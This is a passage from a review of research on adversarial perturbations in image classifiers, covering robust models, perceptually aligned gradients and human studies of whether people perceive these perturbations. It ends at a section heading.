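These results are striking, but some of the correlation between the number of dimensions and the distance is probably built in, because the two measurements are not independent. The samples start as random noise, which already varies in every direction. If a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples stay almost as varied as that noise. The 90% confidence threshold may also exaggerate the trend, because it is much stricter for robust networks. They are typically 60% to 70% confident on ordinary photographs, while standard networks are often more than 95% confident.

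The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 to 20 describes only the photographs in a dataset. People would also confidently recognise a cat in a drawing or a speckled photograph, and Salvatore and colleagues did not measure that larger set. The second method gives only a lower bound for the networks, the sampling failed for one class in each of two networks, and they left out models whose gradients are unreliable. A correlation across 18 networks cannot show whether smaller regions cause robustness or whether adversarial training produces both.

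### Telling the explanations apart

In all of these explanations, a perturbation can look random even though its direction is not, and its appearance depends on the model as well as the photograph. None of them requires the human label to change. They can also all be true of the same network, which might learn many weak but useful patterns, store them in overlapping directions and end up with very large confident regions.

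The two explanations imply different fixes. If the cause is non-robust features in the data, any model trained only for accuracy should learn them, however much room it has to represent features. If the cause is superposition, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features' directions overlap with its own. A network with enough room to keep its features apart should then need larger and more readable perturbations. Widening a network doesn't test this cleanly, because the network may use the extra room to learn more weak features. A cleaner test would reduce the overlaps while keeping the features the same, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to do in real networks.

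Varying weight decay would be a more practical test. Tanay and Griffin found that strong weight decay made the perturbations of a small digit network larger and more meaningful. Stevinson and colleagues found that in CIFAR-10 networks it reduced the dimensionality of the internal representation from 29 to 6 and made attacks follow the interference pattern more closely. They think this could increase vulnerability. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation at each level of weight decay, on both digits and photographs, would show which effect is stronger.

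Researchers could test the account based on confident regions by training a network to shrink those regions without showing it any adversarial perturbations. None of the 18 networks was trained this way. If the network became robust, that would suggest that the size of the regions affects robustness. Digits provide a second test, since Salvatore and colleagues studied only photographs. Paiton and colleagues found far fewer directions in which a small perturbation fools a digit network, so its confident regions should also extend in a smaller share of the available directions. If those regions also filled nearly the whole space, their size could not explain why perturbations look like noise on photographs and sometimes like strokes on digits.

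## Making perturbations of natural images recognisable

Researchers have found two ways to turn the speckle on photographs into something people can recognise. One is to combine many perturbations of the same photograph, so that what they have in common stands out from the noise. The other is to compute the perturbation against a robust model instead of a standard one.

### Averaging over models and noisy copies

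Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suggested that two things hide recognisable features in perturbations. The gradient is noisy, and each network has learned only some of the features that identify an object, so its perturbation contains only parts of the object. If the noise and the missing parts vary from network to network, an average over many networks should be cleaner and more complete. Their average for an image x is

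V(x) = 1/(mn) × the sum of Vᵢ(x + rᵢⱼ) over all i and j

where Vᵢ is the perturbation computed against network i, each rᵢⱼ is a fresh sample of faint random noise, m is the number of networks and n is the number of noisy copies per network. For ImageNet they used 270 networks and 10 noisy copies, which gives 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. They did this for 200 photographs from 20 classes, using DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack and the basic iterative method, which repeats small fast-gradient-sign steps.

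Averaging N independent samples of noise makes the noise √N times weaker, which is a factor of 16 for 270 samples and 52 for 2,700. The true factor is probably in between, because noisy copies that go through the same network give related results. If the perturbations shared a pattern a twentieth as strong as the noise in each, nobody would see it in a single perturbation, but in the average it would be between 0.8 and 2.6 times as strong as the remaining noise.

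For untargeted attacks, the average looked like a negative of the original object. The perturbation of a shark photograph, for example, contained a shark's outline with its brightness reversed. Adding the perturbation to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features that identify the shark. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. They reversed the sign of each perturbation before displaying it and matched its brightness and contrast to those of ordinary ImageNet photographs. They also left the perturbed images unclipped, because clipping alone can add the object's outline to the perturbation, as it does with digits.

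Twelve people labelled each quarter of the 200 averaged perturbations from the basic iterative method, choosing from the 20 classes. Menn and colleagues dropped the best and worst scores in each group and calculated an average accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. They tested perturbations from a single network only on classifiers, not on people, and compared them with averaged perturbations that these classifiers were not used to produce. The table shows how often the classifiers predicted the original image's class, first for perturbations from one network and then for averages.

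| | Basic iterative method | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5.5% → 56.0% | 4.5% → 38.0% | 5.0% → 38.0% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% → 63% | 10% → 46% | 10% → 21% | 10% |
| MNIST | 18% → 57% | 46% → 44% | 17% → 68% | 10% |

The classifiers could not recognise anything in single perturbations of photographs. Single perturbations of digits were already partly recognisable, and averaging made no real difference for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

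The correct answer in all these tests was the class of the original image. People who looked at the shark's perturbation recognised a shark, not the class that the networks now assigned to the photograph. The 80.7% is therefore good evidence that the averaged perturbations act on the visible object, but no evidence that they depict another class.

Menn and colleagues call the appearance of a new class's features the generation effect, and it occurred mainly with targeted attacks. When the target for a Siamese cat was "tiger", its fur and blue eyes turned orange and its stripes became stronger. When the target for a hen was "cock", its crest grew larger and redder. These classes are closely related. For more distant classes, such as a car and a snake, there are many ways to turn one into the other, so the perturbations from different networks tend to cancel out when averaged.

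The evidence for the generation effect is much weaker than the evidence for masking. Menn and colleagues report no recognition test for it. They also enlarged the averaged perturbations until the biggest change was 0.5 before adding them to the photographs. A change of that size can visibly alter a cat's eye colour, so the pictures do not show what the original, much fainter perturbations did.

### Does the average describe a single perturbation?

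Menn and colleagues argue that averaging adds no new information, because the averaged perturbations still fool networks. To compare different perturbations fairly, they kept only the sign of each pixel's change and set the size of every change to 0.02. Perturbations computed against one ResNet-50, a common type of image network, reduced the accuracy of three other networks to 63.3% on average. The averaged perturbations reduced it to 13.2%, and random changes of the same size left it at about 82%.

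The result was different for the ResNet-50 itself. Its own perturbations reduced its accuracy to 0%, but the averaged ones reduced it only to 13.0%, so the average must leave out something that works especially well against this network. The simplest explanation is that each perturbation combines a weak pattern that affects many networks with a stronger part specific to one network. Averaging over networks keeps the shared pattern and removes the specific part, however large it is. Averaging would also remove nearly everything from perturbations like Nakkiran's, which were designed not to transfer.

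An experiment with outlines supports the claim that the shared pattern matters. Menn and colleagues split each averaged perturbation into the part inside the object's outline and the part in the background. The inside part alone reduced the average accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The background part reduced it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although it covered a larger area. These results are still about averages, and a shark in the average of 2,700 perturbations does not mean that a faint shark fooled any one of the 270 networks.

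Menn and colleagues also suggest that recognisable features help explain why Ilyas and colleagues could train a useful network on relabelled images. This explanation is possible for random targets, but Goh's test makes it less likely for fixed ones.

*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) combined images instead of networks. The attack searches for one perturbation that makes a network misclassify a whole category, for example every ostrich as a German shepherd, while mostly not affecting other classes, such as jellyfish. At each step it follows the average gradient over many images. Akhtar and colleagues argue that a perturbation for a single image depends too heavily on that image to be very informative about the classifier in general. Earlier "universal" perturbations, which work on almost any image, contain regular geometric patterns but no recognisable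 objects. They attribute this to the lack of a target class, since such perturbations push different images towards different labels.

When they chose a target class, their perturbations contained patterns related to it. To make these patterns clearer, they used a second version that starts from a seed image and repeatedly strengthens the regions that most activate the network's deeper layers. They conclude that standard networks agree with human perception more than the usual speckle suggests. The second version supports this conclusion because it relies only on signals from the network itself. But it also selects for strong, concentrated structure, which the attack that fools a network on one photograph does not do. Like the average over networks, a perturbation for a whole category may summarise well what a classifier has learned without accurately describing the speckle on any particular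 photograph.

### Large perturbations computed against robust models

Attacking a robust model gives recognisable pictures without any averaging. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the input gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks, only rescaling them and clipping extreme values. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' followed edges and other visible features of the object. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) named such gradients "perceptually aligned" in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*

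Tsipras and colleagues then ran projected gradient descent, allowing much larger perturbations than usual. Attacks on standard networks produced noisy versions of the original photographs, while attacks on robust networks produced images with clear features of another class, which often looked like ordinary members of that class. Gradually blending the original image into the perturbed one gave a plausible sequence from one class to the other.

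The table compares the budgets for these pictures with those for training. The ImageNet networks distinguished only a few broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. The last two rows compare the L2 budgets with the length of a typical image after subtracting the average colour, using the earlier estimates and assuming 224×224 pixels for ImageNet.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, broad classes |
|---|---|---|---|
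| L∞ budget in training | 0.3 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 0.005 |
| L∞ budget for the pictures | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| L2 budget in training | 1.5 | 0.314 | 1 |
| L2 budget for the pictures | 4 | 4.7 | 40 |
| L2 training budget as a share of image length | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| L2 picture budget as a share of image length | 46% | 34% | 45% |

For ImageNet, the pictures needed 50 times the training budget in L∞ and 40 times in L2. For digits, the pictures and training used the same L∞ budget, because that budget is already large enough to alter a digit visibly. The L2 budgets for the pictures are fairly similar across the three datasets, at between a third and a half of the image's L2 norm. So part of the contrast between readable digits and unreadable photographs comes from the size of the perturbations. Size isn't enough by itself, though, since the standard networks still produced noise with the same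 large budgets.

Schott and colleagues found the perturbations of a robust MNIST network hard to interpret, but their experiment was different. They looked at the smallest L2 perturbations that fooled a network trained against L∞ perturbations, while Tsipras and colleagues used the entire perturbation budget.

Tsipras and colleagues accept that changes this large can alter an image's true class, and say that training against them would be impossible. They judged the pictures by eye. A separate experiment is needed to test whether these changes also alter how other people classify the images.

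### The same effect without adversarial training

Adversarial training might change a network in ways unrelated to robustness in general. Kaur and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing, another way to make a classifier robust. A smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary network on them and averages the results. A single noisy copy hardly affects the average, and for many images we can calculate an L2 distance within which the answer cannot change.

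One experiment used a smoothed ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel value, so its typical L2 norm was about the same as a photograph's. Projected gradient descent raised the score of a chosen target class within an L2 budget of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The resulting images resembled the target class, much like those from an adversarially trained network. With the same budget, a standard network produced only grainy patterns.

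With noise of standard deviation 1, the attack tended to produce a single coherent object, while with 0.25 it scattered pieces of the target class across the image. Kaur and colleagues also generated images from blurred random starting points. Parts of these images looked like the intended classes, but the whole was often incoherent. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

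The gradient of a smoothed classifier is an average over noisy copies of the image, as in Menn and colleagues' method, but here the averaging is part of the classifier under attack. The picture therefore describes that classifier directly, and there is no need to check whether an average represents its members.

Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, found the effect in networks that label each pixel of an image rather than the whole image. He blanked out a 100×100-pixel square and filled it in by following the gradient towards the correct pixel labels. A standard network produced fine, noise-like patterns, while two adversarially trained networks usually produced plausible colours and shapes, such as the rudder of an aircraft. The adversarially trained networks failed on faces and could not give a car matching headlights.

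A third network had robust early layers, but the rest were trained in the ordinary way. It resisted attacks better than the standard network but could not fill in the squares convincingly, so robustness in only some layers was not enough. Filling in the squares did not require good segmentation. One of the two successful networks had a mean overlap of only 6.8% between its predicted regions and the true ones, compared with 60.5% for the standard network, probably because it was trained only briefly.

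*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) takes another approach, using networks whose output can never change by more than the L2 size of the change to the input. With a suitable loss, their gradients point towards the nearest real example of another class. Recognisable gradients can also help attackers with model inversion, which is the attempt to reconstruct images like those in a model's private training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that more robust models generally give such attackers gradients with more recognisable structure.

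### Explaining perceptually aligned gradients

Tsipras and colleagues explain the recognisable gradients by arguing that the training budget contains information about human perception. People ignore small changes to pixels, and adversarial training makes a network ignore them too, so the network has to rely on features that people also use. If they are right, gradients should become more recognisable as the permitted changes come closer to those that people ignore, and less recognisable once the budget is large enough to include changes that people notice.

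Menn and colleagues give a more mechanical explanation. Adversarial training roughly amounts to penalising the length of the input gradient, and noise makes the gradient longer without improving the classifier. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, a linear classifier with weights 5 and −3 on these pixels gives exactly the same scores as one with weights 1 and 1. The first pair of weights has length 5.8 and looks like speckle, while the second has length 1.4 and looks smooth, so a penalty on length selects the second. If this is right, any method that shortens the gradient should make it more recognisable, and averaging the gradients of many standard networks should have a similar effect. Randomised smoothing and the masking effect fit both predictions.

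*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation based on the geometry of realistic images. These images are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixels, and researchers often picture them as a thin curved surface, or manifold. Some small changes to a photograph lead along the surface to another realistic image, such as one where a dog's ear is slightly longer. Most lead off the surface and add speckle. A model is off-manifold robust if changes that lead off the surface affect its output much less than changes along it.

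For very small changes, off-manifold robustness and a realistic-looking gradient are the same thing. Split the gradient g into a part along the surface, g_on, and a part at right angles to it, g_off. Small random noise u changes the output by about g · u, and the average square of that change is proportional to ‖g‖². If the noise only leads off the surface, the average is proportional to ‖g_off‖² instead. The model's relative sensitivity to off-manifold noise is therefore

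‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

which is also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. If g_on has length 3 and g_off has length 4, the share is 16/25, or 64%. If training reduces g_off to length 1, the share falls to 1/10, and a picture of the gradient shows mostly realistic changes.

This theorem is close to a restatement, so the explanation depends on why robust training would shrink g_off more than g_on. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a penalty on the gradient applies to both parts equally, but a classifier needs g_on to tell real images apart. Shrinking g_off does not worsen the classifier's performance on the training images, because they all lie on the surface. They support this argument with experiments but say they have no rigorous proof.

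They also prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier, one that knows the exact probability of every class, responds only to the parts of an image that carry information about the class. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same variety of backgrounds, the ideal gradient highlights the animal and ignores the background. Srinivas and colleagues propose that people find a gradient recognisable exactly when it has this property. Their account makes three predictions:

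- As robust training becomes stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold noise should fall before sensitivity to realistic changes does.
- Gradients should be most recognisable at an intermediate level of robustness. Beyond it, the model starts to ignore realistic changes too, and its accuracy falls.
- Robust models should be especially insensitive to visible content that has nothing to do with the class.

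Srinivas and colleagues tested the first two predictions on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training, randomised smoothing and a direct penalty on the gradient. They estimated the surface of realistic images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. To measure how recognisable a gradient was, they compared it with a diffusion model's estimate of the direction that makes an image more probable. Both predictions held for all three methods. On small ImageNet images, the similarity between the gradient and this estimate also declined when training was too strong.

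For the third prediction, they added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction. Both a standard and a robust network were less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, but the difference was much larger for the robust one. This result is harder to derive from the budget alone, because an L2 budget treats pixels in the letter and the digit the same, so the network can only have learned the difference from the labels. The peak at intermediate robustness is less useful for choosing between the explanations, because Tsipras and colleagues' account also predicts that too large a budget does harm.

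Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment casts doubt on the claim that shrinking g_off loses nothing, because some of the speckle evidently corresponds to something that varies among real images. An autoencoder may well discard such faint patterns when it compresses an image, in which case Srinivas and colleagues counted useful patterns as off-manifold noise.

A measurement by Salvatore and colleagues is also evidence against a strong version of the account. They compared the main directions in which real photographs vary with the main directions in which a network's confidently classified images vary. The two sets of directions agreed no better than chance for standard networks, and only slightly better for the most robust networks. This result and that of Srinivas and colleagues can both be right, because Srinivas and colleagues measured gradients close to real photographs, while this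 comparison covers all the images that a network confidently classifies. A robust network may have a realistic gradient at a photograph and still confidently classify a vast range of images that don't look like anything.

### Does training for recognisable gradients make a model robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) asked the reverse question in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained networks on ordinary images, without any adversarially perturbed ones, and added a term to the loss that compares the gradient of each class's score with a reference gradient. The term depends only on the angle between the two gradients, so making the score's gradient shorter does not reduce it.

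Reference gradients are hard to find without a robust model. The simplest reference gradient points from the training image towards the average image of the target class. The most elaborate one is computed with a diffusion model, by taking the direction that makes an image a more realistic member of the target class and subtracting the direction that makes it more realistic in general. The table shows the accuracy of two types of network on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack generated the perturbations, with a maximum size of 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞.

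| Network and training | Ordinary images | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, class-average reference | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18, diffusion reference | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training in L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training in L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Vision transformer, standard | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
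| Vision transformer, diffusion reference | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer, adversarial training in L2 | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |

Training for aligned gradients clearly made the networks more robust. On the ResNet-18, it was somewhat less effective than adversarial training against the attack in the matching norm, and with the diffusion reference it lowered ordinary accuracy by 15 percentage points. On the vision transformer, it worked better than adversarial training, which works poorly for such networks when they are trained from scratch on a small dataset. A heavier weight on the extra term made the gradients more recognisable and the networks more robust.

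In Tanay and Griffin's formula for linear classifiers, turning the weights towards the difference of the class averages moves the boundary away from the images, which suggests why controlling only the direction can be enough. This may also be why the class average worked so well as a reference, although an average CIFAR-10 photograph is a blur that few people could name. Any smooth direction towards the class seems to give much of the gain in robustness, whether or not people would recognise it.

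Aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. Sandoval-Segura cites 2020 work by Aggarwal and colleagues, who trained networks against a weak attack and found that they had recognisable gradients but little or no robustness. A recognisable gradient suggests that a network may be robust, but only testing the network with an attack can confirm it.

### Brain models and counterfactual explanations

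Neuroscientists predict how brain regions respond to pictures by feeding the pictures to a trained image network and fitting a linear formula that converts the network's internal activity into a predicted response. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, built such models for regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes, using brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs.

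Models based on different networks predicted the scans about equally well. But perturbations with an L2 budget of 5, which pilot data suggested was too small for people to notice, drastically changed the standard models' predictions. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The perturbations looked like uninterpretable noise and seldom transferred from one standard model to another, so models with similar accuracy had very different sensitivities.

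Perturbations within that budget did not change the robust models' predictions much. McNeal and Ratan Murty therefore fixed how much the prediction should change and increased the budget until the attack achieved it. For the robust models, the images then changed in ways that match what the regions are known to respond to. Raising the predicted response of the face region made an image more face-like, and lowering it weakened the face. Raising the predicted response of the scene region turned people into parts of the background. These perturbations also transferred well to other models, especially robust ones.

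The comparison between the pictures is uneven because the standard models reached the same change in prediction with a far smaller budget. Their pictures could hardly have shown anything, whatever the direction of the change. Tsipras and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues used equal budgets, and their fairer comparisons lead to the same conclusion. McNeal and Ratan Murty's results are also predictions from models, not new measurements of brains, though other groups have used robust models to design images that drive real brain responses.

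A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different about an image for a classifier to change its answer. Finding one is mathematically almost the same as finding an adversarial perturbation, because both involve searching for a small change that gives a new label. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that the measure of distance determines which of the two the search finds. With pixel distances, the smallest change is usually speckle, so they instead measure distance by the change in a robust network's internal activity, and use an image generator to keep the results realistic. The classifier they explain is a standard one.

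Their method starts with an image, say of a cat, and any example of the target class, say a dog. It finds a path of generated images between the two along which the robust network's activity changes as little as possible. It then moves the dog end of the path towards the cat for as long as the classifier still labels it "dog". On pictures of animals, the endpoint changed the classification 95% of the time, compared with 92% to 98% for four earlier methods. It was also much closer to the original when distance was measured with a different robust network, at 0.31 compared with 1.75 or more, though that measure favours a method that minimises a similar distance. An older method that minimises pixel distance stayed closer in pixels, at 0.73 compared with 1.14.

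The generator and the robust network largely determine what a small, realistic change looks like in these pictures, while the standard classifier only has to give the target label at the end. Each picture shows one meaningful change that is enough to alter the standard classifier's label, though that classifier is probably still most sensitive to speckle.

### Limits of pictures from robust models

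An image made with an L2 budget of 40 does not show what a perturbation of length 1, the training budget, looks like. If the path from the photograph to the new image were straight, the smaller perturbation would cover only a fortieth of it, and the photograph would look unchanged. The path is unlikely to be straight, since Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations resemble the initial gradient less as the budget grows. The final image may therefore not show even the direction of the first small step.

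Training also doesn't directly constrain how a network behaves so far from the training images. The network can behave sensibly for some images and not for others, and a gallery of successful examples doesn't show how often the method fails. Starting from a photograph helps because it already contains much of the finished picture. When Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise, even the most robust networks they tested produced recognisable images for only a few classes.

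The pictures also reflect what the robust network has learned, which differs from what a standard network learns from the same photographs. In Ganz and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on unperturbed images from 93.6% to 86.8% or less. If part of that loss comes from non-robust features that the robust network no longer relies on, its pictures are unlikely to show them. To learn what the speckle on a standard network's perturbations contains, researchers have to attack the standard network.

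## Testing with people what a perturbation conveys

In many studies so far, the researchers judged their own pictures and already knew how the model had classified them. Asking other people gives better evidence, but the result depends heavily on the question they are asked. Suppose a perturbation makes a network classify a handwritten 4 as a 7. The same person could give all the answers in this table.

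| Question about the perturbed 4 | Possible answer | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What is this? (no list of answers) | "A four" | What people see without any prompting |
| Which of the ten digits is this? | 4 | Whether the human label has changed |
| Is this more like a 7 or a 2? | 7 | A slight resemblance, even if everyone sees a 4 |
| A computer misread this digit. What did it answer? | 7 | Whether people can predict the model's error |
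| Has anyone altered this image? | Yes | Whether the change is visible |

Only the first two questions can show that the human label has changed. Free naming is hard to score because someone has to decide whether "some kind of dog" counts as "retriever". Most experiments therefore offer a list of labels.

The length of the list matters a great deal. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested people on 48 "fooling images", which are abstract patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects. One was a round golden blob that the network called a bagel. When people chose between the network's label and a random label from the other 47 images, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When the alternative was the network's own second choice, such as "pretzel", the figure was 62%. When all 48 labels were available, it was 10%. Guessing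 would give 50%, 50% and 2%. The last two averages come from a re-analysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

The wording of the question made little difference for these patterns. People who had to guess the machine's answer from the 48 labels matched it 10.1% of the time, and people asked "What is this?" matched it 10.0% of the time. A fooling image has no obvious label, so the two questions are almost the same. The two questions would be very different for the perturbed 4, because people can see that it is a 4.

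### A hundred digits without the obvious answer

Zhou and Firestone also tested 100 MNIST digits that an attack had altered until a network misclassified them. The attack's inventors had reported that people still gave the original digit, so Zhou and Firestone asked which digit people would choose if they could not give their first impression. They told 200 people recruited online about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers. For each perturbed digit, participants guessed the machine's answer from the nine digits other than the original.

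After exclusions, 164 people remained, and 89% of them matched the network's answers more often than expected by chance. For 73% of the digit images, the share of matching answers was also above chance.

These percentages give the share of people who matched the network more often than chance, not how often they matched it. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that people matched the network on only 16% of trials on average, compared with 11.1% for guessing among nine digits. The two results are compatible because guessing on 100 digits gives 11.1 matches on average, so 12 matches count as above chance. About 43% of people would reach 12 by guessing. If everyone had a 16% probability of matching on each digit, about 89% would reach 12, which is the share that Zhou and Firestone found. Most people apparently picked up a little information, enough for about five extra matches per 100 digits.

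The problem is similar for the 48 fooling images. Dujmović and colleagues estimate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network under the original scoring. None of the 335 people who chose among all 48 labels matched the network on as many as half of the images.

Zhou and Firestone concluded, fairly modestly, that human intuition is a better guide to a machine's errors than people had assumed. Peer reviewers, whose comments appear with *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, asked whether the re-analysis still supported this conclusion. It does for the digits, because a difference of five percentage points over some 16,000 answers is far too large to be chance. But the experiment gives no evidence that the perturbed digits had changed class. Participants could not choose the original digit, so a 4 that everyone still saw as a 4 would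 have been recorded as a 7 or a 2.

The attack also changed as many as 14% of the pixels, or about 110 of 784, and often covered important parts of the digit, so the result may not apply to fainter perturbations.

### Choosing the wrong answers

Dujmović and colleagues ran new experiments, mostly on fooling images, to test how much people's choice of label depends on the other labels offered. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve, and a network classified it as a volcano. In one version of the test, the three other labels were random. In the other, they were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which could also explain an orange curve. Over ten such images, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with the competing ones, when guessing would give 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

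This suggests that people used a colour or a curve to rule out labels, without seeing a volcano. However, Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels by their own judgement. Random labels can raise agreement, but an experimenter determined to lower it can do so just as easily by choosing the labels. When there are only ten classes, offering all of them as labels avoids the problem.

The choice of images had a similarly large effect. For the same ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues tested one set of fooling images that people had rated most like their class and another set rated least like it. People agreed with the network well above chance on the first set and below chance on the second, although the network was equally confident about both. A few selected examples can therefore support opposite conclusions about how well people agree with the network.

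They also compared fooling images made for ImageNet networks with ones made for MNIST networks, offering people ten labels for each image. People chose the network's label for about 26% of the ImageNet images, but their rate for the MNIST images was close to the 10% expected by chance. This reverses the usual pattern, in which perturbations of digits are easier to read than those of photographs. It may be because fooling images do not start from a real digit, so the attack has no strokes to extend or erase.

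Images that fool many networks were not much more meaningful to people. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 fooling images on which ten networks largely agreed. When choosing among competing labels, any two networks gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. Showing that an image fools many networks therefore does not replace testing it with people.

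For photographs, Zhou and Firestone used 22 images, each with a visible patch of noise in one corner that covered about 2% of the pixels. In one image, the patch made a network classify a daisy as a jaguar. People were shown the network's label, a random label and example photographs of both, and they chose the network's label 73% of the time. The inventors of this attack had already noticed that the patches sometimes look like tiny versions of the target class. A person can see something like a jaguar in the corner and still say the picture shows a daisy.

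Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A classifier cannot express this difference because it has to choose the best label on its list, and a person who has to choose between two labels cannot express it either.

They doubt that people could see a gibbon in the famous perturbed panda, even when choosing between only two labels. They suggest that the limits of human eyesight and computer screens may explain this, rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because networks also misclassify images after obvious changes in colour or pose, which people can see and ignore. Both points seem right, the first for perturbations too faint to see and the second for changes that people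 can see.

### Images shown for 63 milliseconds

People with plenty of time rarely misclassify a clear photograph, so a weak effect on their perception is hard to measure. Elsayed and colleagues made the task harder by showing each image for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast noise patterns followed immediately to interrupt further processing. The 38 participants then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

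The perturbations had an L∞ budget of 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, and were large enough to notice on the screen. Elsayed and colleagues computed them against ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each that imitates how the eye blurs the outer parts of a scene.

As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This keeps its size and nearly all its texture, but the perturbation no longer lines up with the object. It is a stricter control than random noise, whose texture people might find more or less distracting than the perturbation's. Flipped perturbations changed the answers of two separate test networks for fewer than 1.5% of images, while upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

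Participants made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. In the cat and dog task, for example, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the upright version. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, appear to report the same data, as the number of participants matches for each task. They found that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

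To check whether the perturbation caused more errors simply by hiding something important, Elsayed and colleagues included trials on which both answers were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a budget of 40/255, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the target more than half the time in all three tasks. The perturbation must have conveyed something about the target, since spoiling a picture of an aeroplane would not make people more likely to answer "dog" than "cat".

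Elsayed and colleagues considered the perturbations too small to change the answers of people with unlimited time. This seems mostly true, but Veerabadran and colleagues later showed about 50 people images of cats and dogs without a time limit. The participants made errors on 13.5% of the images with upright perturbations and 8.9% of those with flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that part of the original effect may have come from perturbations hiding useful parts of the image.

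### Slight preferences without time pressure

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller perturbations, with L∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object, so the object itself could not determine the choice.

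| Two versions of one photograph | Question | People | Choices that matched the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, perturbed to look more and less like a cat to the networks | Which is more like a cat? | 389 | 53–55% |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat", and with the same perturbation flipped left to right | Which is more like a cat? | 396 | 55–57% |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" and towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat? In other blocks: more like a truck? | 389 | 55–57% |

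The percentages are 95% intervals for the average over all budgets and classes. The experiments also used other classes, such as dog, bird and bottle.

In the first comparison, people might have preferred the sharper picture of the cat. In the second, they might have chosen the more distorted version, although a further control counted against that. The third is the most convincing because people's preferences between the same two pictures changed with the question, whereas someone who always chose the sharper or the noisier picture would give the same answer to both questions.

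At the smallest budget, 2/255, people in the third experiment chose the predicted image 52% of the time. A network that was not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If people saw the intended resemblance on some trials and guessed on the rest, they would need to see it on only 4% of trials to reach 52%, since guessing correctly on half of the other 96% would add 48 points. The equivalent figure for the network is about 71%.

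Such a small effect takes a lot of data to detect. Distinguishing 52% from 50% would take about 2,400 answers, even if every answer were independent. This is a good reason to use hundreds of participants, but an effect that is reliably detected can still be small.

When people classified single images, they made relatively few errors, even at 16/255. So the perturbations conveyed a little about the target class but usually didn't change the label people chose. For example, one picture of an omelette can look very slightly more like a cat than another picture of the same omelette, though both still show an omelette.

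The effect also depended on the model. At 16/255, people compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a self-attention network, which can combine information from distant parts of an image at every step. They chose the self-attention version as more like the target 60% to 63% of the time. Its perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and this difference correlated weakly with people's choices.

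### Noticing a change

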